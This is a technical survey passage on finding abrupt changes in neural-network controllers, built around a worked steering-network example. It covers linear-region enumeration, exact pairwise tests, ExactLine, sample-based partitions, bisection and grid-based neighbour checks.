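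García Soto and Prabhakar (2025), in *A Compositional Algorithm for Computing a Switched System Representation*, instead compute the regions of each layer separately and then combine them. If one layer has a region P with map Ax + b and the next has a region Q, the combined region contains the inputs in P for which Ax + b lies in Q. The layers can be combined in any grouping, so the work can run in parallel, and retraining one layer doesn't require recomputing everything. The running time depended more on the number of regions than on the size of the network. Two of their random networks each had five layers of at most seven neurons, but one had 10 regions and took about half a second, while the other had 12,787 regions and took about 138 seconds.

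### The graph of neighbouring regions

The search also produces a region graph, with a node for each region and an edge between any two regions that share a facet. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs*, calls this the ReLU transition graph and treats sharing a facet as equivalent to having activation patterns that differ in exactly one neuron, although this is not quite true.

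*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves that neighbouring regions differ in the activation state of exactly one neuron if the weights are in general position. Gaines and Bi state this requirement as two conditions. Genericity means that any k of a layer's switching hyperplanes (for k up to the number of inputs d) meet in a set of dimension d − k, so no two coincide. Supertransversality means, roughly, that switching surfaces from different layers cross rather than overlap. The weights that violate either condition form a set of zero volume.

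Rounded or zeroed weights can still violate them. If the constants 0.5 and −0.5 inside the two steering ReLUs were both zero, both ReLUs would switch at p = 0, and an algorithm that flipped only one would arrive at an empty region. Two neurons in different layers can also switch together, for example when the later neuron has no constant term and its only input comes from the earlier one through a positive weight. Vincent and Schwager handle such cases with a rule that identifies every neuron that must flip at a facet. They also delete duplicate inequalities before step 3, because each copy would otherwise make the other look redundant and the facet would be lost.

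The converse fails even for ordinary weights, because two regions can differ in one neuron without touching. For example, suppose a second-layer neuron receives 2ReLU(p) − ReLU(p + 3) + 2, which equals |p| − 1 everywhere on the road. This neuron is on where p < −1 and where p > 1. ReLU(p + 3) is on along the whole road, so the patterns at the two ends differ only in ReLU(p), yet the regions are two metres apart. Comparing patterns would connect these regions, but the facet test in step 3 would not.

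In experiments, Dhayalkar finds regions by running small two-input networks on a 100 × 100 grid of points, then connects regions whose patterns differ in one digit. The grid can miss narrow regions, and the one-digit rule can create edges between regions that don't touch. In the steering example, none of 100 evenly spaced positions from −2 to 2 falls on the ramp, so this method would find only the patterns 00 and 11 and leave them unconnected because they differ in two digits.

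Gaines and Bi prove that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of how wide or deep the network is. Checking every pair of neighbours therefore takes at most d comparisons per region on average.

### Why gain is a poor alarm

The change in action across a region is the gain multiplied by the region's extent, so a high gain or a jump in gain is not enough reason to flag a region. On the steering ramp, the change is 50 × 0.02 = 1 rad, but an equally steep region can be so narrow that the action barely changes across it.

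Moderate gains can also add up across regions. Suppose a different controller has five regions in a row, each one centimetre wide, with gains of 14, 18, 22, 18 and 14 radians per metre. The gain changes by only 4 radians per metre between neighbouring regions, and the action changes by at most 0.22 rad within any one region. Over the five centimetres, however, the action changes by 0.86 rad, which is an abrupt change for δ = 0.05 and J = 0.8.

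Gain is more useful for showing that a controller has no abrupt changes than for showing that it has one. The largest gain across all regions is the controller's Lipschitz constant, and if this is at most J/δ, no abrupt change is possible. With several inputs, ruling out an abrupt change this way requires multiplying each input's absolute gain by that input's tolerance and checking that the sum is at most J in every region.

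Logemann and Veith (2024), in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, design a region graph to reveal abrupt transitions. They convert the network into a decision tree whose leaves are linear regions, use linear programming to find neighbouring regions, and label the edge between each pair with a measure of how much the affine map changes. The measure is one minus the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two maps' coefficient vectors, which contain the gains and the constant.

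In the steering network, the vectors are (0, −0.5), (50, 0) and (0, 0.5), so both edges of the ramp get the highest possible value, 1. But the measure doesn't account for size. If the action were 5p to the left of zero and 50p to the right, the gain would increase tenfold and the edge would get 0. A reversal from −50p to 50p would also get 0, because the measure takes an absolute value. Yet an action that stays at 0.01 rad up to p = 0 and then rises at only 0.1 rad per metre would get 0.9. The measure also depends on where the zero of the input scale lies, since moving it changes the constants. It may help someone explore a controller, but a tester can't use it to decide whether there is an abrupt change.

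Logemann and Veith tried the graph on a controller for the mountain car and on one for a simulated power grid. The power-grid controller reads ten voltages and sets the active and reactive power of a solar inverter. Its network has only two regions, and almost all the simulated data fall into one of them. In that region, the absolute gains for reactive power add up to about 0.11, so changing all ten voltages by a tenth of their nominal value would change the network's output by at most about 0.011. The controller then applies tanh to this output, rescales it and clips it, so the tester has to multiply this bound by the scaling factor to bound the change in the action.

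### An exact test over pairs of regions

An exact test looks for the largest difference in action between two inputs at most δ apart. Let region k have the map Cₖx + dₖ, and region l the map Cₗy + dₗ. For a controller with one action, the problem for this pair is:

maximise (Cₖx + dₖ) − (Cₗy + dₗ), with x in region k, y in region l, and each coordinate of x within δ of the same coordinate of y.

The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. A tester solves it for every pair of regions in both orders, including each region paired with itself. If the controller outputs several actions, the tester solves a separate set of programs for each one. If any maximum exceeds J, its solution gives two inputs that prove an abrupt change. If none does, the domain contains no abrupt change, barring rounding errors in the solver. Vincent and Schwager's algorithm outputs all the polytopes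 and maps that this test needs, although they use it to study which states a system can reach.

For the steering network with δ = 0.05, the ramp paired with itself already gives 1 rad. With δ = 0.015, the left and right regions are too far apart to form a pair, and no other pair gives more than 0.75 rad, so the controller passes at J = 0.8.

Testing only neighbouring regions is not enough. In the controller with five one-centimetre regions, the action changes by at most 0.40 rad across any two neighbouring regions, and the 0.86 rad change appears only when the first region is paired with the fifth. For each region, the tester has to move outwards through the graph until every remaining region is more than δ away. This can produce many pairs if the regions are much smaller than δ.

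A solver can also search for the worst pair without a list of regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) represents a ReLU network on a bounded domain as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron records whether it is on. Two copies of this program, with inputs at most δ apart, express the same maximisation over all pairs at once. The formulation needs a constant at least as large as any input to a ReLU. The largest such input in the steering network is 100.5, which the first ReLU receives at p = 2.

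### Boundaries between discrete actions

If a controller picks the action with the best score, its action can jump inside a linear region, where no neuron switches. Suppose the car has only two steering angles and turns left if u(p) is above zero and right otherwise. The network's output on the ramp is 50p, so the steering angle jumps by 1 radian at p = 0, even though the activation pattern is 10 on both sides.

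Such boundaries are easy to find once the regions are known. Every score is affine inside a region, so two scores tie on a hyperplane. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest output, so an input leads to advisory i only if output i is no greater than output j for every competitor j. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality. Adding them to the inequalities that define the region gives a smaller polytope, and linear programming can determine whether it is empty. Each region therefore splits into at most one polytope per advisory. The advisory has a true discontinuity where two of these polytopes meet along a face, and the tester only has to compare the size of the jump with J.

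Vincent and Schwager used this kind of calculation to check a safety property of four ACAS Xu networks. The property forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Two networks violated it, and the algorithm found an unsafe region in 0.01 seconds for each, while three other tools took between 0.7 and 6.7 seconds. Proving that the other two networks satisfied it took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the fastest competing tool, because the algorithm had to go through every region. A search for abrupt changes is likewise likely to finish much sooner when the controller has one than when it has none.

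### Exact pieces along a line

Listing every region becomes impractical for larger networks, but finding every region that a straight line crosses remains cheap. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, do this with an algorithm called ExactLine. It starts with the two ends of a line segment and works through the network:

1. Calculate the number entering each first-layer neuron at both ends, q and r. This number changes linearly along the segment, so if q and r have opposite signs, the neuron switches at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along.
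2. Sort these switching points and cut the segment there. The output of the layer is affine on each piece.
3. Repeat the calculation for the next layer on each piece, and continue to the end of the network.

Across the whole road, from p = −2 m to p = 2 m, the input to the first steering ReLU rises from −99.5 to 100.5. It crosses zero 99.5/200 = 0.4975 of the way along, so the ReLU switches at p = −0.01 m. The input to the second rises from −100.5 to 99.5, so that ReLU switches at p = 0.01 m.

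Two endpoints are enough to describe a piece of a line, however many inputs the network has, while a polytope can have a very large number of corners. Most neurons also stay either on or off along the entire segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

The δ and J check along a line needs no optimisation, only a comparison of the actions at certain pairs of inputs. In each pair, one input is at a cut or an end of the line, and the other is either at another such point or exactly δ away. The largest difference in action always occurs at one of these pairs.

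Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to an ACAS Xu network, varying the distance to an intruder in a head-on encounter. They found a band of "strong left" advisories inside a stretch that was otherwise "weak left". Evenly spaced samples along the same line missed the band. By repeating the analysis on many lines, they also found an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can cause a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

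A line gives no information about inputs off it, so the choice of lines matters. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses 200 random lines per run to estimate the average number of linear pieces in a network. Random lines are likely to cross a ramp that extends across the whole input space, but they can easily miss one in a small corner. Lines between states that the controller visits are a more natural choice for control.

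### Linear regions in trained policies

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted regions along such lines. They connected consecutive states with straight segments and computed exactly where each segment crossed from one region into another. They trained controllers for four simulated walking and swimming robots (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer) with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The 18 network designs had 32 to 192 neurons in one to four hidden layers. Training lasted two million time steps, with five random seeds for each experiment.

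They expected the regions to become much denser where the controller spends its time, because smaller regions allow finer control. To test this, they took the path of the fully trained controller and counted the region changes along it at different stages of training. For HalfCheetah, their main example, the count rose by only about 50 per cent. The density, which is the count divided by the number of neurons and the length of the path, agreed to within 30 per cent across all the network designs. Deeper networks had slightly denser regions.

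The result differs along the path the controller follows at each stage of training. The number of region changes starts near zero and rises quickly as the robot learns to move, but the path gets longer and the density of changes falls. Trajectories produced by random actions have densities in the same range as those of the trained controller. Cohan and colleagues conclude that learning mostly fine-tunes the policy and adds few new regions along its path.

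An earlier project, Cohan's *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), suggested a stronger effect. It plotted the regions of a controller that accelerates an object towards a target based on the object's position and velocity. After training, the regions were visibly smaller near the target. The later study deserves more weight because it covers more tasks and measures density along trajectories, but it reports only averages over whole trajectories, which could hide a local concentration like this.

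Because density rises only modestly during training, checking trajectories for abrupt changes should not take much more computation as training proceeds. The controller can still change abruptly, because density measures how often the affine map changes, not how steep it is. The steering network, for example, has an abrupt change despite having only three regions. Cohan and colleagues trained their controllers on observations rescaled by running averages, a common practice in reinforcement learning, so a tester has to convert δ to the rescaled units before analysing the network of such a controller.

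The finding held for a lunar-lander task, which doesn't involve the repetitive motion of walking. With soft actor-critic, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, the density started high and dropped sharply, then rose as it did with PPO. Controllers trained to imitate an existing PPO controller showed no general increase in density, and their paths crossed far fewer regions.

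## Building a partition from samples when the network cannot be inspected

Computing enclosures or linear regions requires the network's weights. A tester with just a compiled program or a remote interface can only choose inputs and record the actions, and must build the cells from these samples. Two nearby samples with very different actions can prove that an abrupt change exists, but samples cannot rule one out, because the action may change abruptly in a narrow band between them.

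### Cells from nearest samples, triangles and trees

The simplest partition assigns every input to its nearest sample, and the inputs assigned to one sample form its Voronoi cell. With one input variable, the border between two neighbouring samples lies halfway between them, so samples at −1.9 and 2 m give a border at 0.05 m. Which sample is nearest depends on the units, so the tester should first divide each input variable by its tolerance.

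In *Gaussian process modeling of heterogeneity and discontinuities using Voronoi tessellations*, Pope, Gosling and colleagues (2018) join Voronoi cells into larger regions, which may have any shape or consist of disconnected pieces. In each region they fit a separate Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between samples and estimates its own uncertainty. They then take extra samples along the borders.

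A Delaunay triangulation connects samples whose Voronoi cells share a border. With two inputs, the connections divide the space between the samples into triangles. Connected samples are neighbours and therefore worth comparing.

A decision tree splits the samples at a threshold on one input, then splits each group again, with thresholds chosen to keep similar actions together. Its final cells, called leaves, are boxes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to trained policies. On most tasks the trees performed about as well as the networks, but they did much worse on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, probably because 1,024 leaves were too few. The mountain-car tree never grew beyond 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048.

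### Linear models on Voronoi cells

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, look for Voronoi cells in which a linear model can imitate the controller. Their algorithm starts with a single cell:

1. Run the controller for an episode and assign each visited state, with its action, to the cell with the nearest centre.
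2. Fit a linear model to the states and actions in each cell.
3. At regular intervals, retrace the latest episode. If a model's average squared error since the path entered its cell exceeds a limit, and the current state is far enough from the cell's centre, make that state the centre of a new cell.
4. At longer or equal intervals, compare the coefficients of neighbouring cells and merge cells whose coefficients nearly agree.

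Towards the end, the algorithm stops changing the cells and only trains the linear models.

Deproost and colleagues tested this on two tasks with two inputs each. In the first, an agent crosses a unit square to reach a goal in one corner without falling into a pit in the middle. The partition they show has 13 cells. The average return (the total reward in an episode) fell from 16.6 for the original controller to 12.7 for the distilled ones, which failed to avoid the pit from several important states. In the second task, a mountain car with continuous force, the partition has 32 cells, and the average return was 93.48 for the original controller and 93.53 after distillation.

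A partition can achieve the same return as the original controller and still have borders in the wrong places. In the mountain-car partition, the region where the force is negative is much smaller than in the original controller. The published cell centres are also in raw units. Velocity spans only 0.14 units and position 1.8, so velocity has little influence on which centre is nearest.

### Clustering by behaviour

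Nearby inputs can lead to very different behaviour, so another approach is to group the behaviour first and then find which inputs produce each group. Tang and Hauser (2018) did this with optimal trajectories in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts*. As the starting state changes, the best trajectory can switch from one family to another, for example from passing above an obstacle to passing below it. The two families are nearly equally good at the switch, but a single network trained on both tends to average them, and the averaged trajectory may go through the obstacle.

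Tang and Hauser clustered the trajectories, trained a classifier to predict the cluster from the problem's parameters, and trained a separate network for each cluster. They compared clusters chosen by hand with clusters from k-means, an algorithm that groups similar trajectories automatically. For the pendulum, the clusters chosen by hand depend on the final angle. For a car driving to a target position and heading, they also depend on whether the car arrives forwards or in reverse.

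| Successful runs | Single network | k-means clusters | Hand-made clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up, of 1,000 | 717 | 970 to 1,000 | 998 |
| Car, of 10,000 | 6,729 | 9,413 | 9,975 |

When k-means used three clusters, it put two pendulum families into the same cluster, and 970 of 1,000 runs succeeded. All 1,000 succeeded with four or ten clusters. On a quadcopter task with an obstacle, hand-made clusters reduced the average depth of the worst collision from 0.315 to 0.043 distance units. The single network already succeeded every time without the obstacle.

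Prediction error was a poor guide to success. Training the classifier and the pendulum networks together after the initial training lowered the error from 0.030 to 0.026, but successes fell from 998 to 969. The networks had started to average across the jump again.

These clusters describe the ideal behaviour, so an ordinary network trained on the same task may have a steep ramp at their borders. A tester with a simulator could cluster the controller's own trajectories in the same way. But the controller may not jump at every border, because choosing too many clusters divides a continuous family of trajectories.

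### Bisection between two differing samples

Once two samples have different actions, bisection can locate the change. The tester queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends differ more, and repeats until the ends are at most δ apart. For the steering network, the search can start from p = −1.9, where the action is −0.5, and p = 2, where it is 0.5:

| Halving | Midpoint (m) | Action (rad) | Width of the half kept (m) |
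|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| 2 | −0.925 | −0.5 | 0.975 |
| 3 | −0.4375 | −0.5 | 0.4875 |
| 4 | −0.1938 | −0.5 | 0.2438 |
| 5 | −0.0719 | −0.5 | 0.1219 |
| 6 | −0.0109 | −0.5 | 0.0609 |
| 7 | 0.0195 | 0.5 | 0.0305 |

The last two inputs, −0.0109 and 0.0195, are 0.0305 m apart and their actions differ by 1 rad, which proves an abrupt change for δ = 0.05 and J = 0.8. The search took nine queries, including the two starting points, while an even grid with the same spacing would need 129.

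Further halvings distinguish a ramp from a jump. At a true jump of one radian, the difference would stay at 1 rad. Here, the eighth midpoint lands on the ramp and the difference falls to 0.71 rad. After the ninth, both ends are on the ramp, and each further halving of the distance also halves the difference.

The result can depend on the starting points. If the search starts from −2 and 2, the first midpoint is 0, where the car steers straight ahead, so each half contains a change of only 0.5 rad. Halving the right half six more times gives the inputs 0 and 0.031, where the steering angles still differ by only 0.5 rad. The tester should therefore finish by trying other pairs up to δ apart around the same place. In this example, the steering angles at −0.019 and 0.031 differ by the full 1 rad.

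Bisection can also follow the wrong change. If one half contains a jump of 1 rad and the other a gradual change of 1.2 rad, the search goes into the gradual half. Searching both halves whenever the action changes by more than J across each of them avoids this mistake. But if the car steers right on both sides of a narrow band where it steers left, samples from the two sides match and do not trigger a search.

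When the controller has several inputs, the search runs along the straight line between two samples and finds one point on the boundary. Repeating the search for each pair of Delaunay neighbours with different actions finds more boundary points.

### Locating jumps with few evaluations

Numerical analysts face the same problem with simulations that are too slow to run thousands of times. Their methods are most useful to a tester when each query involves a physical robot or a long closed-loop simulation. Limiting the number of queries matters less when the tester only has to run a network that computes its output in a millisecond.

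Polynomial annihilation estimates the size of a jump by combining nearby samples so that any smooth trend cancels. For m + 1 points xⱼ around a location x, the estimate is

L(x) = (1/q) Σⱼ cⱼ u(xⱼ), where cⱼ = m! / ∏ᵢ≠ⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

and q is the sum of the cⱼ for the points to the right of x. With m = 2, equally spaced points a, b and c, and x between b and c, this becomes u(a) − 2u(b) + u(c), which is zero for any straight line. In the steering network, the points −0.075, −0.025 and 0.025 give −0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 1 rad, the full size of the change.

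The method assumes that the function is smooth apart from its jumps. With points spaced h apart, the error near a jump shrinks in proportion to h, and the estimate elsewhere shrinks towards zero like hᵐ if the function is smooth enough. A ReLU controller has ramps instead of jumps, so if the points were much closer together than the width of a ramp, the estimate would approach zero on the ramps too. The spacing should therefore be close to δ.

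Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2014), in *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations*, use polynomial annihilation only to find a few points on the boundary. Their search tests midpoints along each input axis, much like bisection, and labels the surrounding samples by which side of the boundary they are on. A support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between two labelled groups, then extends the boundary to the rest of the space. The algorithm takes new samples near the current boundary, labels them and refits the classifier.

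To label a new sample, the method finds the nearest labelled sample on each side of the jump and copies the label of the one whose output is closer to the new sample's. This is reliable if, within the distance used for labelling, the output on each side varies by less than half the jump. On a model of a genetic switch with four varying parameters, the method needed about 127 evaluations to classify 99 per cent of test points correctly, compared with 31,379 and 91,250 for two earlier methods. Gorodetsky and Marzouk attribute the reduction to the nearly flat boundary, so a tester shouldn't expect the same reduction on a more complicated one.

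Labelling by slope is riskier. *An adaptive minimum spanning tree multi-element method for uncertainty quantification* (2018) classifies neighbouring samples by the gradient between them and describes the choice of threshold as crucial. The steering network's whole ramp lies between the samples at −0.25 and 0.25 m, but the average slope between them is only 2 radians per metre, well below J/δ = 16.

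In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) label each input by whether the output reaches a known threshold. Their sampler moves along the current estimate of the boundary and chooses well-separated points to evaluate next. With a budget of 250 evaluations on a version of the genetic switch, their method sometimes reached an F1 score of 0.99 (1 means no misclassified points), while methods that fitted the output itself never reached 0.95.

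Betti and colleagues assume noise-free outputs and acknowledge that the sampler may not discover a second, separate boundary if the initial samples miss it. Their tests had two to six inputs. A threshold also doesn't distinguish abrupt changes from gradual ones. With a threshold of zero, both the gentle controller u = 0.5p and the steering network have a boundary at p = 0, so the tester still has to measure how much the action changes across it.

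A neural network can also learn the jumps directly. *Discontinuous Neural Networks and Discontinuity Learning* (Della Santa and Pieraccini, 2023) adds a step to a neuron, with a height ε that can be trained along with the weights. The neuron then outputs f(z) + εH(z), where f is the usual activation function and H(z) is 0 for negative z and 1 otherwise. For instance, the network −0.5 + (ReLU(p) + H(p)) − ReLU(p) exactly reproduces the rule "steer 0.5 if p ≥ 0, otherwise −0.5", which no ReLU network can. The on/off pattern of the stepped neurons gives the partition. *Graph-Instructed Neural Networks for Sparse Grid-Based Discontinuity Detectors* (2024) instead trains networks to recognise, from values on a sparse grid, which points are near a jump.

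Della Santa and Pieraccini tested their stepped network on 50 random functions, each with two inputs and one curved boundary. The network put 91 per cent of points in the correct region on average, against 86 to 90 per cent for polynomial annihilation with different tolerances. The median was 97 per cent for the network and about 99 per cent for polynomial annihilation, which was usually almost perfect but sometimes failed badly. Its classification spreads outwards from one corner until it meets a jump, so a single missed jump can let it continue into the other region. The network seldom failed that badly, although it was given the number of regions, two, in advance.

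### Jumps that the fitted partition adds

A surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the controller, can jump where the controller does not. Suppose a tester fits a two-leaf tree to the controller u = 0.5p on the road from −2 to 2 m. The average actions in the two halves are −0.5 and 0.5 rad, so the tree jumps by 1 rad at p = 0, while the controller changes by only 0.025 rad over 5 cm. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures the consequences on a pole-balancing task by recording how often a distilled tree reverses the force. The original network holds the pole steady with smoothly varying forces, while the tree keeps switching between fixed force levels.

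Linear models reduce these false jumps but don't remove them. For the smooth controller u = p³/8, the least-squares lines are 0.45p + 0.2 on the left half of the road and 0.45p − 0.2 on the right. The surrogate therefore drops by 0.4 rad at p = 0, where the true action is almost constant.

Jumps also appear in the linear models that Deproost and colleagues published for the task with the pit. Halfway between the cell centres (0.407, 0.150) and (0.583, 0.303), just below the pit, one model gives a vertical action of −1.64, which the task's limits cut to −1, and the other gives 0.23. Deproost and colleagues observe such jumps at the cell borders and say the original controller has some too. The coefficients alone don't show whether this jump is one of them, so the tester has to query the original controller on both sides of the border.

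Stepped networks also add borders. One of Della Santa and Pieraccini's networks produced more than 100 regions for a function with a single short line of jumps, and most of these regions were separated by negligible jumps or none. To merge regions, Della Santa and Pieraccini rank each step by its height and how much the output changes without it, then keep only the highest-ranked steps. The user has to choose how many to keep.

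Smooth surrogates have the opposite fault and can hide jumps. Betti and colleagues note that Gaussian processes with smooth kernels tend to blur jumps and misplace the boundary. Interpolating between the corners of a triangulation also turns a jump into a ramp as wide as the gap between samples. If the samples on either side of the steering network's jump are at −0.25 and 0.25 m, the interpolated action changes by only 0.1 rad over 5 cm, so a controller that should fail would pass if only the surrogate were checked.

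## Comparing neighbouring regions to locate abrupt changes

Once every cell has a range of actions, the remaining task is to compare the cells. The procedure below does this for a grid of boxes with sound enclosures.

### The algorithm

1. Scale the inputs so that one tolerance δ applies to all of them. Lay out a grid of boxes at least δ wide in every direction, and compute an enclosure of the action for each box.
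2. Build the region graph, with a node for each box and an edge between any two boxes that share at least one point.
3. Give each edge a joint range, which runs from the lower of the two boxes' minimum actions to the higher of their maximum actions.
4. Flag every box whose own range is wider than J and every edge whose joint range is wider than J. If there is nothing to flag, the controller passes.
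5. Refine the result by halving the flagged boxes and the boxes at the ends of flagged edges. Compute new enclosures, and compare all pairs of pieces that contain inputs within δ of each other. Drop the flag if no pair exceeds J. Otherwise continue until two actual inputs confirm the change or the pieces reach a minimum width.
6. Put flagged edges that share a box into the same group. Each group approximates one surface across which the action changes.

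A controller with several actions needs a separate range and J for each one. If the controller chooses among discrete actions, the joint range is the largest difference between any two actions possible in the pair of boxes.

A box's range lies within the joint range of each of its edges, so testing the edges alone would catch every change in a grid of two or more boxes. Testing the boxes as well shows whether the change is inside a box or between two.

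*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) uses a similar refinement step to check for contraction, meaning that neighbouring trajectories draw closer together over time. With n state variables, it splits the domain into 2ⁿ boxes, tests each one, and splits every failing box into 2ⁿ again. The bounds become exact in the limit as the boxes shrink to points. When a tester uses samples instead of enclosures, neighbouring boxes can share grid points, and *Graph-Instructed Neural Networks for Sparse Grid-Based Discontinuity Detectors* recommends storing the evaluations at those points for reuse.

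### The steering network on 80 boxes

With δ = 0.05 m, the road from −2 to 2 m divides into 80 boxes of width δ, with 79 edges between them. Linear bounds with the best slopes give the exact range of steering angles in every box.

| Edge at (m) | Left box (rad) | Right box (rad) | Width of joint range (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
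| the other 76 | same as right box | same as left box | 0 |

At J = 0.8 rad, the check flags only the edge at p = 0 and no boxes. The two boxes that meet at this edge have centres at −0.025 and 0.025 m. These centres are 0.05 m apart and their steering angles differ by 1 rad, which confirms an abrupt change. Centres are good points to try first in any grid whose boxes are exactly δ wide, because the centres of touching boxes are never more than δ apart.

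With plain interval enclosures, each of the 40 boxes on the right has a range at least 4.5 rad wide, so the check would flag all of them and the one real change would be hard to find.

The position of the grid affects what the check flags. If one box runs from −0.025 to 0.025 m, it contains the whole ramp, and the check flags that box and both of its edges. On a coarse grid, two boxes that meet at p = 0 have a joint range of 1 rad, so the check still flags the change but locates it only to within four metres.

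### Why a clean result rules out an abrupt change

If two inputs x and y differ by at most δ in every coordinate, at most one cut of the grid can lie strictly between xᵢ and yᵢ, because the cuts in each coordinate are at least δ apart. The two values are therefore in the same interval or in adjacent intervals, which share an endpoint. Taking a shared value in every coordinate gives a point in both boxes, so x and y are in the same box or in two boxes that touch. The joint range of those boxes contains the controller's actions at x and y. If no box or edge has a range wider than J, the actions at any two such inputs differ by at most J, so the controller has no abrupt change.

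The argument works only if the grid's cuts run all the way across the domain. It fails for boxes laid like bricks, even if every box is wide enough. Suppose δ = 1 and two rows of boxes meet along the line y = 0. The lower row has a cut at x = 0 and the upper row has one at x = 0.5. The inputs (−0.05, −0.05) and (0.55, 0.05) are 0.6 apart, but they lie in the lower-left and upper-right boxes, which do not touch.

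Adaptive splitting keeps the guarantee if it starts from one box, always cuts at the midpoint and never makes a box narrower than δ. Each box then starts and ends at a whole multiple of its width from the edge of the domain, so two boxes that don't touch are at least one box width apart in some coordinate. Cuts at other places, such as the points where neurons switch, can produce the brick pattern. The tester then has to compare every pair of boxes within δ of each other, even if they don't touch.

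### Corners and narrow boxes

Boxes that meet only at a corner must count as neighbours. Consider a controller with two inputs, p and q, whose action is the average of u(p) and u(q), where u is the steering network. On the grid of 0.05 m boxes, the four boxes around the origin have these ranges:

| Box | Range (rad) |
|---|---|
| p and q both negative | −0.5 to 0 |
| p negative, q positive | −0.25 to 0.25 |
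| p positive, q negative | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| p and q both positive | 0 to 0.5 |

Two boxes that share a side have a joint range of at most 0.75 rad, so a check that compares only such pairs would pass the controller at J = 0.8. But the action changes from −0.5 rad at (−0.01, −0.01) to 0.5 rad at (0.01, 0.01). The check detects this change only if it also compares the diagonal pair, which has a joint range of 1 rad.

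With n inputs, a box in the middle of a grid has 2n neighbours across its faces but 3ⁿ − 1 neighbours in all (8 for two inputs and 728 for six). A tester can avoid storing pairs of diagonal neighbours by comparing boxes only across faces and lowering the threshold from J to J/n. Any two touching boxes are at most n steps apart through faces, so if no comparison exceeds J/n, their actions differ by at most J. The lower threshold causes more false alarms.

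If the box width w is smaller than δ, as many as δ/w cuts (rounded up) can lie between two inputs δ apart, so the check has to compare boxes up to that many steps apart in every coordinate. With boxes 5 mm wide, the steering ramp covers four boxes. The action changes by 0.25 rad in each and by 0.5 rad over any two neighbours, so every edge passes at J = 0.8. The abrupt change first shows up between boxes three steps apart, which have a joint range of 1 rad. To rule out every abrupt change, the tester has to compare boxes up to ten steps apart.

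The refinement step has the same problem. If the tester compared only touching pieces, any continuous controller would pass after enough halving with tight enclosures, however steeply its actions changed.

Refinement is still necessary because wide boxes cause false alarms. On a stretch of road where the action is 10p, the action changes by 0.5 rad over 5 cm, which is acceptable. But two neighbouring 5 cm boxes span 10 cm and have a joint range of 1 rad, so the check flags their shared edge. Halving the boxes and comparing pieces up to two steps apart reduces the longest span to 7.5 cm and the joint range to 0.75 rad, so the check no longer flags the edge.

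### Gaps between enclosures

A search for neighbouring cells whose ranges don't meet would never find any in an ordinary ReLU or tanh network, because such a network is continuous. Two neighbouring cells share a boundary point b, and the controller's actions inside either cell come arbitrarily close to u(b) as the input approaches b. Both enclosures are closed intervals, so both contain u(b), however steeply the action changes.

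A gap between the enclosures proves a discontinuity along the whole shared boundary. A gap can appear only if the enclosures cover just the interiors of the cells. For example, one version of the controller steers 0.5 rad if u(p) is above zero and −0.5 rad otherwise, so its action at p = 0 is −0.5 rad. If the right-hand cell includes p = 0, its range includes −0.5 rad, which is also the action in the left-hand cell, and the ranges overlap despite the jump. Without the shared point, the ranges are −0.5 rad on the left and 0.5 rad on the right, with a gap of 1 rad.

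The boundary also has to coincide with the jump. If the controller jumped at p = 0.013, the jump would be inside the box from 0 to 0.05 m. That box would contain both actions, so its range would overlap its neighbours' ranges. Box boundaries line up with the jumps only by chance, but a tester can guarantee the alignment by using linear regions and cutting them where two scores tie.

When the action changes steeply but continuously, there is no gap between the action ranges of neighbouring regions. Proving that such a change is abrupt therefore still requires finding two specific inputs, at most δ apart, whose actions differ enough. A wide combined range over the two regions is not sufficient proof, because the inputs that produce its extreme actions may be more than δ apart.

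Overlap also simplifies the choice of tolerance when splitting boxes. A continuous controller's enclosures on neighbouring boxes overlap, so if each is at most J/2 wide, their joint range is at most J. A tester who can split boxes to this tolerance without needing any box narrower than δ therefore finds no abrupt changes, and doesn't have to compare edges.

### Groups of connected boxes

Removing the flagged edges often breaks the region graph into separate groups, or connected components. In the steering example, removing the edge at p = 0 leaves two groups of 40 boxes, one where the car steers right and one where it steers left. On the shifted grid, the box that contains the ramp becomes a third group by itself.

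Groups help find islands, such as the band of "strong left" advisories that Sotoudeh and Thakur found inside a "weak left" area. *STACHE* (2025) uses a similar idea to explain controllers with discrete states. It defines the robustness region of a state as all the states that share its action and are connected to it in a graph. In its example, a taxi controller chooses to drive south for many passenger locations and destinations. The regions contain hypothetical variations of the starting state, some of which the system may be unable to reach.

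Boxes in the same group can still have quite different actions. The action of the controller u = 0.25p goes from −0.5 to 0.5 rad across the road, but it changes so little between neighbouring boxes that they all stay in one group. Two separate groups can also have the same action, as when the car steers right on both sides of a strip where it steers left.

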